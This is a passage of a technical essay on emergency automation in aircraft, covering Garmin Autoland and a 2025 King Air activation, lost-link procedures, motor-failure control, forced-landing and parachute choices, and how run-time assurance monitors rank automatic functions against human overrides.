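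If Autoland activates automatically, people on board have two minutes to cancel it before it begins to fly the aircraft, compared with at most ten seconds if someone activates it by pressing the button. The pilot can also cancel it later by pressing the autopilot disconnect button.

Autoland looks for an airport within 200 nautical miles, or within the range of the remaining fuel if that is less. It ranks the candidates by factors such as weather, wind and runway length, and it needs a published satellite-navigation approach. It also uses stored terrain and obstacle data to plan a safe route. The Civil Aviation Authority's notice and the FAA's overview describe the rest of the sequence:

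| Stage | What Autoland does |
|---|---|
| Activation | Sets the transponder to the emergency code 7700, broadcasts a mayday and alerts Garmin by satellite |
| Next 25 seconds | Flies straight and level unless terrain or an obstacle is close, which gives controllers time to move traffic |
| On the way | Follows a route with at least 1,000 feet of vertical clearance and announces the destination and expected landing time |
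| Within 12 nautical miles | Switches to the airport's own frequency once it is low enough, and repeats its intentions every 90 seconds |
| Approach and landing | Follows a satellite-guided approach and uses a radio altimeter to time the flare |
| On the runway | Steers along the centreline, brakes to a stop, shuts down the engines on some types and announces that the runway is blocked |

Autoland does little to adapt to other traffic. It can't detect other aircraft, and it doesn't follow resolution advisories, the climb or descend instructions from the collision avoidance system TCAS. If another aircraft's advisory depends on Autoland complying, that aircraft's system may have to reverse it. Autoland can't abandon an approach and climb away, even if a vehicle is on the runway. It may land against the flow of traffic. If it loses the satellite signal, it flies straight ahead until the signal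 returns.

These would be serious faults in a system for everyday use. Garmin argues that an aircraft whose only pilot has collapsed will very probably crash, so a less reliable system can still save most of the people on board. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, described the situation to The Air Current as "post-catastrophic". Airliners that land themselves in fog use duplicated or triplicated equipment and specially equipped runways. The FAA and its European counterpart accepted lower standards for Autoland, although neither Garmin nor the FAA has said exactly which requirements the regulators relaxed.

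LeClair and colleagues apply much the same reasoning to ground collision avoidance, where the system has to do better than the pilot would have done. That standard is close to zero when the pilot is unconscious, but much higher when the pilots are awake, as they were the first time Autoland landed an aircraft in a real emergency.

### The flight of N479BR

N479BR is a 1984 Beechcraft King Air B200. According to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*, a workshop in Missouri fitted it with Autoland in February 2025. On 20 December 2025, it left Aspen, Colorado, at 1:43 p.m. with two pilots and no passengers. As it climbed through about 23,000 feet, it suddenly lost cabin pressure.

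The pilots put on their oxygen masks. The emergency descent mode engaged automatically, followed by Autoland, which chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. Tracking data in AOPA's *King Air autolands in Colorado* show the aircraft level at 18,000 feet at 2:05 p.m., about 25 nautical miles from the airport. That is 3,000 feet above the default emergency descent altitude, possibly because of the mountains below or the aircraft's settings.

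An automated voice then reported "pilot incapacitation" on the tower frequency and announced a landing in 19 minutes. The aircraft circled down near the airport while the controller cleared the surrounding airspace. Shortly before it landed, he cleared it to use any runway, in case somebody on board could hear him. It touched down about 36 minutes after take-off. By AOPA's timings, that was only eight or nine minutes after the announcement, so either the 19-minute estimate was far too long or the published times are imprecise.

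Two people climbed out with their bags while the propellers were still turning. Neither needed treatment. The controller expected the airport to stay closed for 30 to 60 minutes.

Early news reports repeated the automated message. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*, for example, noted that nobody had released the pilot's condition or the nature of the incapacitation. Two days after the flight, the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, explained that both pilots had been conscious throughout and had decided to leave the system engaged, a correction Ryan published in *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*. The operator blamed the mistake entirely on Autoland's automatic announcements, which use fixed wording written for an incapacitated pilot.

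At least one of the pilots made a radio call, although the tower also believed that the aircraft had no working radio and AOPA could not explain the crew's apparent silence. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* quotes another pilot who heard a man, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report on the emergency frequency that the aircraft had lost pressure. The Air Current cites a recording in which one of the crew explained that they could use only that frequency. They would have had to cancel Autoland to change it.

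The FAA announced an investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, was still collecting information to decide whether to open its own. Neither appears to have published a finding by October 2026. The account of the pilots' thinking therefore comes from their employer, which had an interest in defending them. The pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current wrote about the flight.

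### Leaving the system engaged

The pilots could have taken control at any point, and the operator maintains that they were ready to do so. BGS's *Autoland in Practice*, a flight school's article about the event, gives three to five minutes of useful consciousness at 25,000 feet without oxygen, but the crew had their masks on and so had much longer.

Buffalo River Aviation said the crew left Autoland on because the aircraft was in icing cloud over mountains, nobody knew why the cabin had lost pressure, and the crew couldn't hand over only part of the work to Autoland. Turning it off would also have been risky because, if the oxygen had failed too, both pilots might have passed out before either could turn it back on.

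The argument against is that nobody had certified Autoland for use with a conscious crew. The B200's flight manual supplement limits it to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, although a captain may depart from the rules in an emergency. Suppose Autoland fails once in 100 landings and an alert crew in the same conditions fails once in 1,000. Autoland is then much safer than an unconscious crew, but an alert crew that hands over the landing makes an accident ten times as likely, unless it notices when Autoland goes wrong and takes over. It would have to correct nine in ten of Autoland's failures to match the safety of landing the aircraft itself.

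That standard is demanding for pilots who have not been told what to look for. The Air Current reported that the flight manual supplement doesn't mention that Autoland can't go around. It also could not establish whether any operator had formal training for pilots who monitor the system. If the runway is blocked, pilots who expect the system to go around might wait too long to take over, because an aircraft approaching at 100 knots covers the last half nautical mile in 18 seconds. At 18,000 feet, the crew could easily have reversed the decision to leave the automation alone, but near the ground they had only seconds to do so.

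None of this shows that the pilots chose badly. A crew in cloud, with ice on the wings and a fault it doesn't understand, may be much less reliable than the one in the example. If Autoland had let conscious pilots use the radio normally while it flew, it would have removed some of the confusion, and the pilots wouldn't have had to choose between all of its functions and none. Garmin has said it is learning from the event.

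*Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reports that more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models carried Autoland by October 2026. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) counted only one real activation. Nobody has yet needed the system for the emergency it was built for. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%, so the case for Autoland rests almost entirely on Garmin's testing.

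### Diverting without a command link

An uncrewed aircraft that loses its link also loses its remote pilot, even if nothing else is wrong with it. The allowance that regulators gave Autoland doesn't apply to such an aircraft, because its designers chose to fly it without anyone on board and its automatic landing has to work routinely. Reliable Robotics is developing an autopilot that should eventually fly the Cessna Caravan without a pilot on board. The company therefore designs the system to meet at least the normal safety requirements for small aeroplanes, according to The Air Current.

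The aircraft first has to decide that the control link is lost. *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, by Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues, describes a 2020 proposal to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN aviation agency. Within 30 nautical miles of the departure or arrival airport, the aircraft would wait 30 seconds before declaring lost link. Elsewhere it would wait four minutes, and a Caravan at 160 knots covers nearly 11 nautical miles in that time. The wait prevents a brief dropout from causing a diversion, but terrain and traffic systems must be able to act before the declaration.

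After the declaration, the aircraft changes its transponder code to 7400 and normally continues on its route for a set time so that controllers can react. It then diverts, enters a holding pattern or continues the planned flight. Under RTCA's guidance, DO-400, an arriving aircraft flies to the last point that the controller cleared it to, completes its published arrival route if it is already on one, goes to the start of the approach in its flight plan, and lands.

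These rules make the aircraft predictable but can take it through heavy traffic. Sakakeeny and colleagues simulated 99 Caravan flights into Fort Worth Alliance Airport amid traffic recorded on a January morning in 2022. The recorded aircraft couldn't react, so the researchers counted how many came too close to each Caravan as a rough measure of how often a controller or another pilot would have had to act.

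| Arrival from | Original flight plan | Standard lost-link route |
|---|---|---|
| Northwest | 4 / 3 | 4 / 3 |
| Southwest | 6 / 2 | 4 / 3 |
| Northeast | 6 / 3 | 4 / 3 |
| Southeast | 7 / 5 | 8 / 6 |

The figures are the median numbers of aircraft per flight that came within 1,000 feet vertically and within five nautical miles (first figure) or three nautical miles (second figure) horizontally. From the southeast, the standard procedure sent the Caravan over Dallas-Fort Worth International, one of the busiest airports in the world. A detour around the area cut the medians from 8 / 6 to 4 / 3.

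The detour adds flying time, which matters if fuel is low, but during most of that time few other aircraft are nearby. Eleven flights per route on one morning are too few to rank the procedures precisely. Flights on the same route could meet zero to eight aircraft, depending on when they flew. That is a reason to choose a lost-link route before each flight, based on expected traffic, and to give it to controllers in advance.

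The landing was also partly hypothetical. The researchers assumed that the Caravan would need a Category III instrument landing system, the kind airliners use in dense fog. Only one runway end at Alliance has such a system, and no landing system is yet certified for routine use by uncrewed aircraft.

### Redistributing thrust after a motor failure

A lost link leaves minutes or hours to respond, but the one-kilogram quadcopter in the first section was on its side a quarter of a second after a rotor stopped. The flight controller, the computer that sets the speed of each motor hundreds of times a second, must stabilize the aircraft before anyone can choose a landing site.

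In normal flight, the controller works out the total thrust and the turning torques it wants, and then solves for the rotor thrusts that produce them. For a hexacopter, which has six rotors, it solves

$$B\,f=\begin{bmatrix}T\\ \tau_{\text{roll}}\\ \tau_{\text{pitch}}\\ \tau_{\text{yaw}}\end{bmatrix},\qquad 0\le f_i\le f_{\max}$$

where *f* lists the six thrusts, *T* is the total thrust, the τ terms are the torques, and the matrix *B* describes each rotor's position and direction of spin. When a motor fails, the controller sets that rotor's thrust to zero and solves for the rest. It may detect the failure from the motor's speed or current, or because the aircraft has started to rotate in a way that its last commands don't explain.

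If a six-rotor aircraft whose neighbouring rotors spin in opposite directions loses one rotor, it can hover steadily only by stopping the opposite rotor too. Each of the remaining four then carries a quarter of the weight instead of a sixth. This requires 50% more thrust and about 22% more speed from each rotor and, by the usual approximation for hovering rotors, about 22% more power overall. The motors need that much spare thrust, plus some for control.

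The damaged hexacopter also can no longer perform certain combinations of tilt and turn, because the rotor opposite the failed one can push up but can't pull down. The controller normally gives up precise control of heading, since the aircraft can still hover while pointing the wrong way but will crash if it can't control its tilt.

Mark Mueller and Raffaello D'Andrea showed in 2014 that a quadcopter with a missing propeller can still hold its position if the controller lets it spin continuously. The controller keeps the spin axis pointing the right way by varying the thrust of two of the remaining rotors during each rotation. Those two each carry about half the weight, twice their normal share, so many heavily loaded quadcopters couldn't do this.

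Detection has to be fast because the quadcopter in the earlier example has tilted less than one degree after 20 milliseconds but 14 degrees after 100 milliseconds. The designer therefore decides beforehand which kinds of control the aircraft will sacrifice, and the controller applies that choice.

When a helicopter's engine stops, the pilot has only a second or two to reduce the pitch of the blades so that air flowing up through the rotor keeps it turning, a manoeuvre called autorotation. AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026) reports that Skyryse, a California company, demonstrated automated touchdowns from autorotation in a modified Robinson R66 in 2025. Skyryse plans to sell an emergency landing system for helicopters and aeroplanes, but the system is not yet certified and has no release date.

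### Finding a forced-landing site

Once the aircraft is stable, it may have enough control and energy to reach a chosen landing site. The computer first rules out sites that are too far away. A fixed-wing aircraft without power can glide a distance of roughly its height times its glide ratio, so one that glides ten metres for every metre of height lost can reach 1.5 kilometres from 150 metres up in still air. A multirotor is limited by its battery. If it has 60 seconds of power left, needs 20 of them to descend and flies at 10 metres per second, it can reach sites up to 400 metres away.

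NASA's Langley Research Center built Safe2Ditch, a program that runs on board small drones and chooses where they land in an emergency. It monitors the aircraft's health and estimates how far it can still fly. It then compares the sites in its database, such as open fields away from roads and buildings, and directs the autopilot to the best one within reach.

Because a database can't show who is in a field at a given moment, Safe2Ditch uses a camera to look for moving people or vehicles as the drone approaches, and switches to another site if it finds them. In NASA's flight tests, small drones detected movement at the chosen site and diverted. But those tests posed a fairly simple problem, and a system that looks for movement may miss someone lying on the grass. Each switch also uses energy, so the drone eventually has to land at the site it has chosen.

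To avoid that position, Ella Atkins and colleagues, working with NASA, have developed methods for assured contingency landing that prepare landing sites and paths in advance for failures at different points on a route. If no prepared path fits the failure, the onboard computer plans a new one. A safe landing also depends on the route, which people can choose calmly before take-off. A drone that can fly only 400 metres after a failure will spend much of a two-kilometre crossing over rooftops without a safe site in reach, however good its planner is. A longer route along a river might keep one within reach throughout.

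### Releasing a parachute

If the aircraft can't be stabilised, a parachute may be the only option left. An automatic release typically compares tilt, rotation rate, vertical acceleration and descent speed with limits set by its designer. An aircraft that is upside down or in free fall has clearly lost control. The system stops the motors so that the propellers don't cut or tangle the lines, then fires the parachute.

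The longer a parachute takes to open after a failure, the higher the drone must be for it to work. A drone with a top falling speed of 20 metres per second would fall about 8 metres if the system needed 0.3 seconds to detect the failure and one second to open the parachute. It would fall about 90 metres if a remote pilot had to release the parachute over a link with a two-second delay, clicking as fast as the pilots in NASA's tests of pre-filled commands. Small drones in the United States generally have to stay below about 120 metres, so a remote pilot's release would come too late for much of a typical flight.

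A four-kilogram drone that hits the ground at 20 metres per second carries 800 joules of kinetic energy, while one that descends under a parachute at 5 metres per second carries 50. US rules for drones that fly over people limit injury to what a rigid object would cause by transferring about 15 or 34 joules, depending on the category. A drone that crumples transfers only part of its energy, so one carrying 50 joules might meet the higher limit, but this would need testing.

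ASTM F3322, a US standard for parachutes on small drones, calls for 45 test deployments. Even if all of them succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. That rate may be acceptable for a backup needed only after something else has failed, but having such a parachute would not justify flying a drone with an unreliable motor over a crowd.

Releasing the parachute also gives up control over where the aircraft lands. The four-kilogram drone takes 20 seconds to descend from 100 metres under its parachute, and a wind of 8 metres per second carries it 160 metres in that time. A damaged hexacopter that can still steer to an empty field should usually do so, keeping the parachute in reserve in case a second motor fails.

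On crewed aircraft, people have usually made the decision. On Cirrus aircraft, the pilot or a passenger pulls a handle to release the whole-aeroplane parachute. The manufacturer credits the parachute with saving 270 lives since 2002, according to The Air Current. As with N479BR, critics have argued that some of the pilots involved could have landed normally.

### The values built into the choice

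A program that selects a landing site has to compare different kinds of harm. In simplified form, it picks the reachable site *s* with the lowest

$$J(s)=w_g\,G(s)+w_o\,O(s)+w_a\,A(s)$$

where *G* is the expected number of deaths on the ground, *O* the expected number among the occupants, and *A* the expected damage to the aircraft and other property. The weights *w* state how much each matters relative to the others. Sensors and maps can help to estimate *G*, *O* and *A*, but no measurement can supply the weights.

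Suppose a drone worth $20,000 can reach a park or a pond. Landing in the park carries a one-in-1,000 chance of killing somebody and a 10% chance of destroying the drone. Landing in the pond is certain to destroy it, but the chance of killing somebody is one in a million. If damage is counted in dollars, the program chooses the pond only if *w*_g is above about $18 million per death. The US Department of Transportation uses a value of a little over $13 million when it decides whether safety measures are worth their cost. If a programmer set *w*_g to that figure, the drone would land in the park, where it is more likely to survive but also more likely to kill somebody.

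Many people would find that choice wrong, since the people in the park gain nothing from the flight and never agreed to the risk. The designer could forbid any site where the risk to people exceeds a fixed limit, and consider the aircraft's value only when choosing among the remaining sites. But setting that limit is also a value judgement, and the program still needs a rule for when every site exceeds it.

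The choice is harder with passengers on board. Suppose an air taxi carrying four people can ditch in a lake, with 0.2 expected deaths among the occupants, or land on a road, with 0.04 among the occupants and 0.1 on the ground. If every life counts equally, the road is better, at 0.14 expected deaths against 0.2. If a death on the ground counts more than 1.6 times as much as one on board, the program chooses the lake. Giving more weight to deaths on the ground is reasonable because the passengers accepted the risk of flying and the people on the road did not. Equal weight is also reasonable because it saves the most lives on average. Passengers might want to know which weighting the aircraft uses before they buy a ticket.

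Even Autoland contains judgements of this kind. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's notice, Autoland is unlikely to choose an airport that handles more than 15 million passengers a year. This keeps a disabled aircraft from blocking a major hub, but a pilot who has had a heart attack might reach a doctor later. For most flights, the delay is probably small.

The estimates can be as disputed as the weights. A population map based on a census shows where people live, so at midday it may show an office district as nearly empty and a deserted suburb as crowded. A program that relied on such a map would steer towards the offices, even if its designer had given the people on the ground a very high weight.

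A human pilot choosing between a road and a lake makes the same kind of judgement, usually in seconds and without stating a rule. With software, somebody has to make that judgement before the flight, so regulators and the public have a chance to object, but only if the manufacturer discloses the weights. A supervisor who learns of the emergency when the aircraft is already gliding towards the lake has little time to question them.

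## Priority between automatic functions and human commands

An aircraft's terrain system, traffic system and landing planner may each work well alone but conflict when two of them respond at once. Only one set of commands can reach the flight controls, so the designer has to rank the automatic functions and human commands in advance.

### Run-time assurance

Most of the systems described so far share a basic architecture called run-time assurance. A primary controller flies the aircraft in normal conditions. A monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to cross a safety limit, and if it is, a switch gives control to a simple, trusted backup. In Auto-GCAS, the primary controller is the pilot, and the backup is the roll to wings level and the 5 g pull.

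Only the monitor, the switch and the backup have to be trustworthy, so the primary controller can be a human, an ordinary autopilot or a neural network that nobody can fully verify. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can change the primary controller without re-verifying the safety mechanism. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests of this principle on drones meant for cities, using safety software that runs independently of the autopilot.

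The monitor has to check whether the backup could still recover, as Auto-GCAS does when it predicts its escape path. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car going 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall hasn't hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash.

Instead of switching, the safety software can adjust the primary command, as Guardrails did on the VISTA. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, use a filter of this kind:

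$$u=\arg\min_{v}\ \lVert v-u_{\text{des}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad b_i(x,v)\ge 0\ \text{ for every limit } i$$

Here *u*_des is the primary controller's command, *x* is the aircraft's state, and each *b*ᵢ is negative for commands that would break limit *i*. The filter outputs the permitted command closest to *u*_des.

If the primary controller commands a descent of 1,500 feet per minute when only 600 is safe, a filter reduces the rate to 600, while a switch discards the command and starts a prepared climb. The filter disturbs the flight less and avoids chatter, in which a switch flips rapidly between two controllers near a limit. But a switch is easier to verify because its backup has only a few known manoeuvres, which pilots also find easier to understand. Switching therefore suits a last-moment escape, and filtering suits a limit that the aircraft approaches gradually. Filtering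 doesn't suit a resolution advisory (RA) well, because the other aircraft may be relying on the full climb or descent.

Automatic functions and human commands can also work together. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues planned a flight test in which a neural network would fly an aircraft into formation with another. A filter would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a set boundary, called a geofence. If the filter failed, the test aircraft's own safety limits would switch off the experimental software, and a safety pilot on board could take over at any time.

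### What the standard leaves open

The main standard for this architecture is ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains a draft of the revision. The trusted parts have to meet the level of assurance that the primary controller's task would normally require. For every condition in which the primary controller may operate, the designer also needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer has to add it or forbid flight in that condition.

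When there are several monitors, the switch must receive one unambiguous choice, based on clear priority logic. The standard doesn't prescribe that logic, so two aircraft could both comply and resolve the same conflict in opposite ways. Nagarajan and colleagues list choosing between monitors as a problem that needs more research.

One approach is the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), which NASA developed with the FAA and the US Department of Defense for both piloted aircraft and uncrewed aircraft without a command link. It has separate monitors for terrain, traffic, geofences and other dangers. Mark Skoog, who led the work, argued in Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021) that a single monitor for everything would be as hard to certify as an artificial intelligence system.

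Each monitor calculates how bad the consequence would be if it were denied control, and a component called the "moral compass" gives control to the monitor with the worst consequence. The weights for these consequences come from separate "rules of behavior", which a regulator could set. In *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, Hook and Skoog add an integrity manager that checks the system's data and health, and a second switch so that the safety monitors can still work in an emergency.

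The flight evidence is limited. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* describes a test in which control passed between route following, a geofence and ground avoidance. *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021) reports that testing then moved from aircraft to simulators because of the pandemic. Shield AI (2025), a defence company, reports flight tests of a multi-monitor system that sits between its mission software and the flight controls. Such tests can show that control passes correctly between monitors, but a poor ranking of the monitors might become apparent only in a rare conflict between them.

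### Traffic, terrain and a geofence

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft is flying level at 100 knots towards a ridge. Another aircraft is coming head-on and will pass 100 feet above it in 24 seconds. The traffic system issues a resolution advisory to descend at 1,500 feet per minute, but the terrain monitor calculates that the aircraft must start climbing within eight seconds to clear the ridge. A geofence lies 500 metres to the left, and the ground to the right is open.

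The results below assume that the other aircraft holds its course and altitude, that this one climbs at 1,000 feet per minute and turns at 30 degrees of bank, and that it changes direction instantly.

| Manoeuvre | Result after 24 seconds |
|---|---|
| Follow the RA throughout | The aircraft hits the ridge |
| Descend for 8 seconds, then climb | It clears the ridge but is only about 33 feet below the other aircraft |
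| Climb at once | It is 300 feet above the other aircraft, after climbing through its altitude |
| Turn 90 degrees left | It is about 970 metres to the side but has crossed the geofence |
| Turn 90 degrees right | It is about 970 metres to the side and within all the limits |

A designer might reasonably rank terrain first, traffic second and the geofence third. If each monitor takes control only when its own limit is close, the aircraft first descends to avoid the traffic and then climbs to avoid the ridge. This sequence, shown in the second row of the table, ends in a near-collision because the terrain monitor's climb does not account for the other aircraft.

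Traffic systems have some protection against descending into the ground. Draft requirements in Scheff's review would end an automatic RA when the aircraft enters a region where RAs are inhibited, or when a more urgent alert, such as a stall warning, appears. But TCAS measures the aircraft's height above the ground directly below, so it might inhibit a descent too late if there is a ridge ahead.

EVAA could rank the dangers the other way round. Skoog classifies a mid-air collision as a loss of life and an uncrewed aircraft's collision with the ground as a loss of property. The traffic monitor would then keep control and the aircraft would hit the ridge. Sacrificing the aircraft to protect the people in the other one would be right if there were no other option and nobody was on the ridge, but a right turn would avoid both collisions. Skoog's diagram of a later version includes a list of "non-viable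 maneuvers", apparently so that the monitor in control can avoid manoeuvres that another monitor has ruled out.

A joint calculation looks for the right turn from the start. The US Air Force's Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System (Auto ICAS) combines ground and air collision avoidance for several aircraft. In general, a joint calculation can give each possible manoeuvre *i* a score equal to its smallest margin,

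$$m_i=\min\{m_{i,\text{terrain}},\ m_{i,\text{traffic}},\ m_{i,\text{fence}}\}$$

and choose the manoeuvre with the highest score. The climb might also score well if the other aircraft really did stay level. But when two traffic systems coordinate, they may already have agreed that this aircraft will pass below, and the other may be climbing too. The calculation therefore has to include that agreement as a limit.

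This method can still miss a safe escape that isn't on its list of manoeuvres. The Air Force's earlier system for avoiding other aircraft considers nine manoeuvres, according to Hobbs and colleagues. The method also has to compare different safety margins, such as height above a ridge in feet and distance from a fence in metres, on a common scale. One bad position estimate can make every margin wrong at once.

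If the ground to the right were blocked too, every manoeuvre might break some limit. The scores would then depend on the scaling, and the filter described earlier would have no solution. The designer still needs a fixed order of priority for such cases, under which the aircraft crosses the geofence before it risks a collision, unless crossing would endanger people. The best arrangement is probably a joint calculation that uses this order only when no manoeuvre stays within every limit.

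### Where the human ranks

In ASTM's standard, whether a human ranks above or below the automation depends on the human's role. The monitor can overrule a human who is the primary controller, but a human who serves as a recovery function takes over when the automation fails. In one of the standard's examples, a machine-learning autopilot flies a small aeroplane, trusted software corrects its mistakes, and the pilot can disengage the autopilot or take the yoke as a last resort.

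A remote pilot can be the primary controller but not the only recovery function, because the standard requires a recovery function that works in fast events and without a link.

If one person has both roles, the aircraft needs a way to distinguish commands given in each role. Small stick movements shouldn't cancel a terrain escape, but deliberately pressing a disengage button might. Existing systems make this distinction in different ways.

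| System | Override before the manoeuvre | Override during the manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-GCAS on a fighter | The pilot can switch it off or choose smaller terrain buffers | The pilot can interrupt the recovery |
| Garmin Autoland | People on board can cancel within two minutes of an automatic activation, or up to ten seconds of a manual one | The pilot can press the autopilot disconnect button |
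| Automatic RAs in NASA's ACAS Xu trial | The remote pilot can disengage the function | The remote pilot must click "Disengage" before changing the manoeuvre |

Accounts of Auto-GCAS seem to disagree about how much control the pilot has during a recovery. Skoog told Aviation Week that the system briefly locks the pilot out, while the requirements Hobbs and colleagues describe allow the pilot to interrupt a recovery. Both could be true if normal stick movements don't stop the recovery but a separate control does. The lockout can't be total, because the student in the Arizona rescue woke up and pulled harder during the recovery.

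All three systems ultimately let a deliberate human command override the automation. This is safer on the fighter and in Autoland, where the pilot is on board and the command takes effect immediately. A command sent over a link may arrive after the aircraft's situation has changed from what the pilot saw.

### When an override arrives late

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft will meet another at the same altitude in 25 seconds. It automatically starts to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, and if nobody interferes it will pass 625 feet above the other aircraft. A supervisor believes that descending would be better and orders a descent at the same rate. If the order takes effect *d* seconds after the climb began, the vertical separation when the aircraft meet is

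$$25\,\lvert 25-2d\rvert\ \text{feet}$$

At the start of the manoeuvre, a descent would have been as good as the climb. A descent begun after eight seconds (the median response of six seconds in the earlier example, plus two for the link) leaves 225 feet of separation. One begun after 12.5 seconds, exactly half the time available, returns the aircraft to its original altitude as the other aircraft arrives. A distracted supervisor with a median response of 12 seconds would do little better, leaving 75 feet.

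An order to level off is less dangerous than a reversal, since at 12.5 seconds it leaves about 310 feet instead of none. But levelling off can still be fatal during a terrain escape, when the aircraft may need the whole climb.

The simplest remedy is to lock out human commands during the manoeuvre. This suits a terrain escape that lasts five seconds, because a remote pilot could hardly improve it in that time. But the lockout also prevents anyone from stopping a manoeuvre caused by a bad sensor, so it should expire after a fixed time even if the automation hasn't finished.

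Alternatively, the onboard computer can accept only commands that pass a safety check. Tabassum and Bai's software checked late pilot commands this way and changed unsafe ones where it could. In the example, the computer would reject a descent at 12.5 seconds but might accept a right turn added to the climb. However, if the computer is climbing to avoid a hill that exists only in a faulty terrain map, a check that uses the same map will reject the pilot's correct command to descend. The check needs a second source of data, such as a radio altimeter, so that it doesn't block commands that would correct the computer's errors.

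The human can also use the veto in advance. Auto-GCAS doesn't activate during landing or aerial refuelling, and pilots can reduce its terrain buffers for low flying. The requirements in Scheff's review would let a remote pilot disarm and rearm automatic collision avoidance without affecting the rest of the autopilot. Link delay hardly matters, since the human decides before the emergency. Someone may forget to switch the protection back on, so it should come back on automatically when the aircraft leaves a chosen area or a set time has passed.

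For an uncrewed aircraft, advance inhibition combined with a safety check is usually better than an unrestricted override. To allow an override during the manoeuvre, the designer has to start the warning early enough. Scheff cites guidance from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, that requires the warning time to cover the pilot's response and the link delay in both directions.

### The Überlingen collision

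On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller working alone in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

The controller couldn't see the RAs and repeated his instruction. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, but the crew followed the controller and descended. The Boeing's crew also descended, following TCAS. The aircraft collided about 36 seconds after the RAs, killing all 71 people on board.

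The collision would probably have been prevented if both crews had followed only TCAS or only the controller. The German accident investigation bureau's 2004 report found that the rules for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual treated the controller's instructions as the more important protection, so its crew had to decide within seconds which instructions to follow. International rules now require pilots to follow a TCAS resolution advisory even when a controller contradicts it.

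Connecting TCAS to the autopilot wouldn't have been enough. The Tupolev would have started to climb, but a crew that trusted the controller more than TCAS could have disengaged the automation and descended. With an uncrewed aircraft, the controller's instruction would also have to pass through a remote pilot and a link, so it could arrive even later in the manoeuvre. The controller, the remote pilot and the onboard software need to follow the same order of priority.

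The collision also suggests that overriding an RA should be harder than overriding a terrain escape. Unlike terrain, the other aircraft can respond to what this one does, and it may be descending because the two systems have coordinated for this one to climb. A human who reverses the climb endangers people on the other aircraft, who can't know about the change.

### Handing control back

The automation needs a rule for when to return control after the danger has passed. Hobbs and colleagues call a system "unlatched" if it returns control as soon as the aircraft is back within its limits, and "latched" if it waits for a separate release condition, such as a fixed time, a particular flight state or a human's decision. Auto-GCAS is latched only until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. A system that returned control exactly at the limit could take it back a moment later, so the release point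 should be some distance inside the limit.

When an automatic function releases control, a fighter pilot takes over at once, but on an uncrewed aircraft the onboard autopilot should normally take over first and put the aircraft in a state it can maintain for some time. This could be a hover for a multirotor, or a circle clear of terrain, traffic and geofences for a fixed-wing aircraft.

Before the remote pilot takes control, the ground station should also replace its stored commands with the aircraft's current altitude, heading and speed. Suppose the aircraft was at 5,000 feet when it began to avoid traffic and is now level at 5,600. If the station still holds the old target altitude, the aircraft will start to descend as soon as the pilot takes control, perhaps towards the traffic it has just avoided. Scheff cites a US rule that engaging or disengaging an airliner's autopilot may cause no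 more than a minor disturbance to the flight path.

Before taking back control, a remote pilot would need at least the 21 seconds' notice in the earlier example, and more time to work out what happened during the manoeuvre. If the autopilot handed over at the end of a countdown before the pilot was ready, nobody would be in control, which would create a new emergency. The autopilot should therefore keep control until the pilot explicitly accepts it, and the display should always show which of them is flying.

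A supervisor of several aircraft may receive two such requests at once. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Exercising a Contextual Framework for Increasingly Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2026) helps designers divide functions between a pilot and an aircraft, but it assumes one pilot for each aircraft. When one person supervises several, the software must also rank the requests. An aircraft with ten minutes of fuel left should come before one that can circle for two hours, even if its request arrived later.

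## When the automation acts wrongly

Ranking the automatic functions in the right order helps only if each one has correctly identified the danger. A faulty sensor, for example, can make level flight look like a stall, and the automation then has the authority and speed to put a safe aircraft in danger.

### Four kinds of failure

| Failure | Was the aircraft in danger beforehand? | What happens |
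|---|---|---|
| No action when needed | Yes | The system does nothing |
| Action that fails | Yes | The system acts, but the aircraft still crashes |
| Nuisance activation | No | The system works as designed and acts needlessly |
| Erroneous activation | Usually not | A fault, such as bad sensor data, makes the system act |

Nuisance and erroneous activations differ in cause, and usually in consequence. A nuisance activation interrupts the flight and may lead the pilot to switch the system off, while an erroneous activation can cause an accident. LeClair and colleagues add that a needless activation is more than a nuisance if it would lead to an accident unless somebody quickly corrected it, even if every component worked as designed.

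Tests don't always separate the four. Hook and colleagues sorted simulated flights by whether the system activated and whether the aircraft crashed. The system activated in 49,804 of 64,493 flights, and all but 771 of those ended safely, which gives the 98.5% success rate they reported. They recorded no missed activations, after discarding one flight that had started too close to the terrain.

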